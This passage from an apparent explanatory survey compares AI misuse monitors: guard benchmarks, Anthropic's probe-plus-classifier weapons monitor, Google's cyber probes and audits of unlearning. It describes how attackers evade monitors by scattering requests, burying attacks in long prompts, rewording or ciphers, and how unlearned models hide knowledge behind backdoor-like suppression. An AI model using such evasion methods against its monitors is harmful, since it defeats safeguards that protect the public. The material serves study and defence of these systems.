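| Llama Guard 4 | Fixed | 1.0 | 73.7 | 92.2 |
| WildGuard | Fixed | 48.1 | 42.7 | 62.9 |
| OmniGuard | Fixed | 54.0 | 84.0 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | Fixed | 67.9 | 60.1 | 78.4 |
| ShieldGemma | Adjustable | 91.1 | 77.4 | 94.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Adjustable | 92.8 | 87.0 | 94.6 |
| Shieldstral | Adjustable | 89.3 | 87.3 | 92.9 |

PolyGuard, another guard with a fixed policy, also scored 1.0 on psychological harm overall. Age alone doesn't explain the difference, since ShieldGemma dates from 2024 and Llama Guard 4 from 2025. Guards with adjustable policies have an advantage in this test because the task is to decide whether a text matches one particular category, and some of the texts are harmful in other ways.

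A score of 1.0 means that a guard caught almost none of the matching texts, but Llama Guard 4's overall score of 1.0 on psychological harm exaggerates its weakness. The overall score comes from separate texts and questions, not from averaging the narrower categories. Llama Guard 4 also scored 1.0 on political harm overall, despite scoring 92.2 on election misinformation. It detected some manipulation but was weak on the other three kinds of psychological harm, scoring between 5.8 and 19.6.

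Even the best scores don't measure the harms in Lu and colleagues' conversations. The psychological category covers manipulation, emotional blackmail, defamation and unsubstantiated claims, but not delusion or dependence. The guards also classified single texts, so the test could not measure harm that accumulates over many turns.

The election scores have a similar limit. A language model produced the texts by rewriting harmless ones as election misinformation, so a guard could score well by recognising how such claims usually sound. Waibl and colleagues state that the filters they tested classify harmful intent and types of content and do not check factual accuracy. A plausible false report with no suspicious wording could pass both a text guard and an activation probe.

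## Deployed monitors and model audits: weapons and cyber misuse

AI companies have built activation monitors specifically for weapons and cyber misuse, so the evidence on these harms includes measurements on real traffic and long, paid attempts to break a defence. Researchers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models, and audits now test whether that knowledge is really gone.

### Anthropic's two-stage monitor

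Anthropic's monitor covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version used one text classifier for the user's messages and another for the model's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past this version by scattering a request through harmless text or by disguising the answer. Anthropic then switched to a single classifier that reads each answer together with the conversation before it. The single classifier was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run.

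The final version adds a linear probe that checks every conversation first. The probe reads the guarded model's activations as the model writes. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, probes that read every layer worked better than probes that read only some.

Training such a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would push the probe to treat those as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the training loss at each token $t$ by the probe's own score there:

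$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the average score over the latest 16 tokens, and $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. With $\tau = 1$ and scores of −2, 0 and 3 at three points in an exchange, the weights are about 0.01, 0.05 and 0.95. If the exchange is harmful, the low score on its harmless opening adds almost nothing to the loss. In a harmless exchange, the score of 3 accounts for most of the loss, so training strongly discourages isolated false alarms.

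When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final decision uses both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the combined score is −0.7, which is below a cutoff of 0, so the answer would go ahead. The probe can be oversensitive because its alarm only triggers a second check, but the classifier never checks an exchange that the probe doesn't flag. If the probe flagged 98% of harmful exchanges and the classifier caught 95% of those, the system would catch 93%. Karne found that probes often miss softly worded requests that a model would answer, which makes these requests a particular concern.

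The probe adds almost no computation. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attempts to break the system, the probe was nearly as effective as the Haiku classifier, with an attack success rate of about 1.4%, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the two scores worked better than using either one, apparently because the probe and the classifier made different mistakes.

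The researchers compared four versions of the system:

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for messages and answers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

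The probe's main advantage is that it uses about an eighth of the compute of the next most efficient system. The paper's abstract emphasises lower refusal rates, but they are lower than the 0.38% reported for an earlier deployment. Two of the other systems in the table refused fewer queries than the final one.

A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. People trying to break the final system found one such vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours. None of them found an attack that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty programme did find such attacks on the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort.

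One vulnerability is too few to estimate a precise rate. If the final system had been no stronger than the oldest one, attackers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence that the final system is stronger than the middle two is weaker still. The tests also used different questions, rewards and guarded models. They support the claim that the low-compute system is about as robust as the high-compute ones, but not that it is more robust.

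### Google's probes for cyber misuse

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe probes for a single domain, cyber misuse. The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and score only the user's input. Cyber misuse is hard to monitor because attackers and network defenders may ask nearly the same question.

Long inputs caused the worst failures. A linear probe with plain averaging missed 99.1% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, many of which contained whole code repositories. If a 200-token attack scores 5 per token and the other 899,800 tokens score −1, the average is −0.999, barely above the −1 the prompt would score without the attack. The researchers' chosen probe instead takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest, so harmless text elsewhere doesn't lower the score. It missed 3.0% of the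 long attacks, although its training data contained no long prompts. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked, but multiplied the training cost by 22.

The following table compares the chosen probe with the averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read each prompt as text and judged it:

| Test prompts | Chosen probe | Averaging probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
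| Ordinary short prompts, wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts, wrongly flagged | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations, wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 8.2% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks, missed | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks, missed | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns, missed | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
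| Known jailbreaks, missed | 2.4% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
| Attacks newly reworded to avoid detection, missed | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

The overall error rates were 2.6% for the chosen probe and 2.0% for Flash. Both are weighted averages in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack. That weighting makes sense when nearly all traffic is harmless, but it makes the probe look much better at catching attacks than it is. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt.

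Google's researchers also tested a two-stage system, but with two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the higher one, and sends the rest to Flash. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, never blocks anything without the second classifier. Google's system sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone. The margins of error were wide, so the evidence that the system saves money is stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

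Google has used these findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. The published error rates come from test sets, so they don't show how often the deployed probes flag real users or miss real attacks.

### Error rates at a million conversations

Suppose Anthropic's final system monitors a million conversations with one query each. At the rates measured on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe would send 55,000 of them to the second stage, which would clear more than 99% of those, and the system would refuse the remaining 500.

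Some of those 500 refusals may be correct, so 0.05% is not quite a false-positive rate. If 100 of the million conversations were harmful and the system stopped 90, the other 410 refusals would be mistakes. The false-positive rate would be 0.041%, but 82% of the refused users would have done nothing wrong. If 400 were harmful and the system stopped 360, only 140 refusals would be mistakes. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, so a developer has to review a sample of the refusals to tell them apart.

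Google's chosen probe, used without a second stage, would wrongly flag about 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, or 7,000 in a million. The rate would be nearly ten times as high, about 6.7%, for harmless security questions, so people who work in security would be wrongly flagged more often.

### Requiring evidence in more than one place

Technical vocabulary causes many of these false alarms, because a biologist and someone planning an attack may both name the same pathogen. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, released in April 2026, He, Sel and colleagues argue that earlier probes let a few high-scoring tokens decide the result. Their probe averages the $K$ highest window scores instead:

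$$z_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{t \in T_K} \bar z_t$$

The set $T_K$ contains the $K$ positions with the highest scores, and each $\bar z_t$ is again an average over 16 tokens. Suppose $K$ is 3, a harmless chemistry discussion has window scores of 6, −2, −3 and −4, and a harmful one has scores of 4, 3, 3 and 1. A probe that used the maximum would score the harmless discussion 6 and the harmful one 4, rating the harmless one as more dangerous. The new rule gives the harmless discussion 0.3 and the harmful one 3.3.

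In practice $K$ is 8, but the windows overlap, so a single extreme token falls within 16 consecutive windows and could still raise all eight top scores. To counter this, the training also penalises uneven scores within harmless exchanges. The researchers don't apply the penalty to harmful exchanges, where a dangerous request and its follow-up may be far apart. In one set of chemical tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaging the top windows raised the score from 78.9 to 81.0, and adding the penalty raised it to 81.7. Repeated runs varied by up to about three points, so each change's contribution is uncertain.

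The main result is a 35.55% relative increase in the share of harmful exchanges caught when the probe may flag 1% of harmless ones. For example, a probe that had caught 60% would now catch about 81%. With a 1% false-positive rate, the probe would still raise about 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations, so it would need a second stage.

He and colleagues tested the method on biological weapons, chemical weapons and a general collection of high-stakes conversations. They compared it with a version of the language model that they had fine-tuned as a classifier. On Llama, the scores on a measure that emphasises low false-positive rates were:

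| Domain | Segment-level probe | Fine-tuned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82.2% | 82.4% |
| Chemical | 76.3% | 66.4% |
| General high-stakes | 66.5% | 74.0% |

The researchers trained a separate probe for each domain, so the results don't show whether a biological probe would detect chemical threats. On Llama, the biology probe worked best on the output of the attention step, and the chemistry probe worked best on the output of the MLP. A developer who wanted one probe for both domains would have to read both outputs or use activations that weren't the best for at least one domain.

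The researchers attribute the weaker general result partly to shorter conversations and partly to vague definitions. Experts had helped write the rules for biological and chemical harm, but the general collection used broad rules that no expert had checked.

The probe can detect harmful text only if the model can decode it. When the researchers encoded harmful text with simple ciphers, the probe did little better than chance because the model couldn't decode the text. After they trained the model to decode the ciphers, the probe reached an AUROC of up to 98.85% without being retrained. They did not test the probe against attackers who knew about it, and they report that long professional discussions full of technical terms still cause false alarms.

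### Training a model to lose dangerous knowledge

A monitor leaves the model's dangerous knowledge intact, whereas unlearning is further training that aims to remove it. A well-known method from 2024, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), works on activations. As *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) summarises it, RMU moves the activations on hazardous text toward a random direction and preserves those on other text. In simplified form, the training loss is:

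$$L = \lVert h_{\text{new}}(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert h_{\text{new}}(x_r) - h_{\text{old}}(x_r) \rVert^2$$

The text to forget is $x_f$, and the text to retain is $x_r$. The vector $u$ is a random direction that stays fixed during training, $c$ sets how far along $u$ the activations should move, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight goes to preserving activations on the retained text. If the target $c\,u$ is $(6, 8)$ and a hazardous passage gives $(2, 5)$, the first term is 25, and training reduces it by moving the activation toward the target. If the activation for a harmless passage has moved from $(4, 1)$ to $(4, 3)$, the second term adds $4\alpha$, and training reduces it by moving the activation back. RMU moves harmful activations toward a fixed random target, whereas representation rerouting only pushes them away from their original values.

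The researchers who introduced RMU also created WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) uses it in the usual way, treating a lower WMDP score as stronger forgetting and a higher MMLU score as better preservation of general knowledge.

With four options per question, a model that knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest should score

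$$s = k + \frac{1 - k}{4}$$

A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest should score 55%, and one that knows none should score 25%. Developers of unlearning methods therefore aim for 25%. But a model could also score 25% if training had damaged its ability to select answers it still contained.

Earlier findings gave reason to suspect this. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* cites a 2024 result by Doshi and Stickland, who found that ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated data restored supposedly removed knowledge. That data couldn't have taught the model the hazardous facts again. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which changing the questions could reveal information that a standard test suggested was gone.

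### An audit of unlearned cyber models

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic examined public models that other teams had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They conclude in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), a Chinese news report on the audit, gives some detailed figures. The test has 1,987 questions, and in the usual format the model picks a letter from A to D. Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25% in this format. The auditors then removed the letters and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each answer. 14 of the 23 models still assigned the highest probability to the correct answer on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

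Suppose a model gives the text of the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the text of each wrong answer 0.005. The correct answer is still four times as likely as any wrong one. But if unlearning has disrupted the step that turns this preference into a letter, the model may choose letters at random and score 25%.

The probability test has its own weaknesses. A model could favour a correct answer without knowing the fact if that answer sounds more natural than the wrong ones. Using only questions that the original model got right could make this worse, since some of those were probably easy to guess. A model that fails the test may have lost the knowledge, or the knowledge may just be better hidden, so the results for the remaining nine models do not prove that removal succeeded.

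For this reason, the auditors also looked inside the models. An MLP contains many neurons, and each neuron $j$ adds a vector to the residual stream:

$$\text{contribution}_j = a_j(x)\, w_j$$

The activation $a_j(x)$ depends on the text, but the vector $w_j$ is the same for every text. A neuron with $w_j = (0, 2)$ and an activation of 0.5 adds $(0, 1)$ to the residual stream. If unlearning raises its activation on cybersecurity text to 5, the neuron adds $(0, 10)$, which could overwhelm the part of the residual stream that carries the answer. Comparing each neuron before and after unlearning can therefore show whether the training removed the computation that produces the answer or added something that interferes with it.

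The auditors found two kinds of interference, according to 新智元. In some models, cybersecurity text sets off a disturbance that disrupts the rest of the computation. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular trigger activates. RMU's training goal would probably produce something similar, because it rewards a model for scrambling its activations whenever it reads hazardous text. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test produced this kind of interference.

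In other models, the correct answer seems to form in the middle layers and then disappear near the output, where altered neurons suppress it. If unlearning had erased the fact, the answer should not appear in the middle layers. The auditors also changed the activity of some of these neurons, and the models' preferred answers changed too. This is better evidence of suppression than a difference in neurons between two models, since unlearning could alter many neurons unrelated to the answers.

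The audit covers only cybersecurity, so the same methods might work better or worse on biology and chemistry. Hiding knowledge can be acceptable for a company that keeps its weights private, because the user still doesn't get the answer, but it is a much weaker safeguard for a model with public weights, which anyone can train further.

Developers might train models to pass such audits. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) tested this on eight unlearning methods and 398 public models, using a different audit that estimates how close a fact is to reaching the model's output. Adding the audit score to the training objective improved the score, but attackers then recovered more of the supposedly unlearned knowledge, so an audit of this kind is useful only if developers don't train models to score well on it.

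### Narrow coverage as a choice

A monitor is easier to test if it covers only weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic could write eight test questions about weapons, with a marking scheme for each, and then pay people to attack the system for months. A marking scheme for manipulation would be much harder to write because manipulation depends so much on context. He and colleagues' probe had weaker results on loosely defined high-stakes conversations, which suggests that this difference matters in practice.

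False alarms also add up across monitors. If a company ran 14 monitors, one per harm category, and each wrongly refused a different 0.05% of conversations, together they would wrongly refuse 7,000 in every million. A company that will accept only 500 per million has to choose which harms to prioritise. Mass-casualty weapons are a clear priority because a single successful attack could kill thousands of people. Fraud causes less damage per case but is probably far more common, so ranking harms by severity alone could leave a larger total harm with less protection.

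The strongest results cover only weapons and cyber misuse. All eight of Anthropic's test questions concern weapons, and all of Google's attack prompts concern computer security. Neither result is evidence that a company's model resists scams or emotional manipulation.

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach, using a separate text classifier to score each request and answer in 14 harm categories, including fraud. The classifier is mainly meant to help staff review logged conversations. When allowed to flag 5% of safe items, it caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful answers. It did better than every competitor on requests in 11 categories, but chemical weapons and cyber offence were among the three exceptions. It caught 61.1% of chemical weapons requests, compared with 65.6% for the best competitor. That competitor was also a general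 system, so the gap doesn't prove that specialised monitors are better.

A monitor that flags 5% of safe items would flag 50,000 in every million. That is far too many to refuse, but reviewers may be able to manage them by starting with the highest scores. A company could therefore block weapons requests with a narrow monitor and search its logs for fraud with a broad one. Log review happens after the user has received the answer, so it can lead the company to close a scammer's account but can't stop the first scam message.
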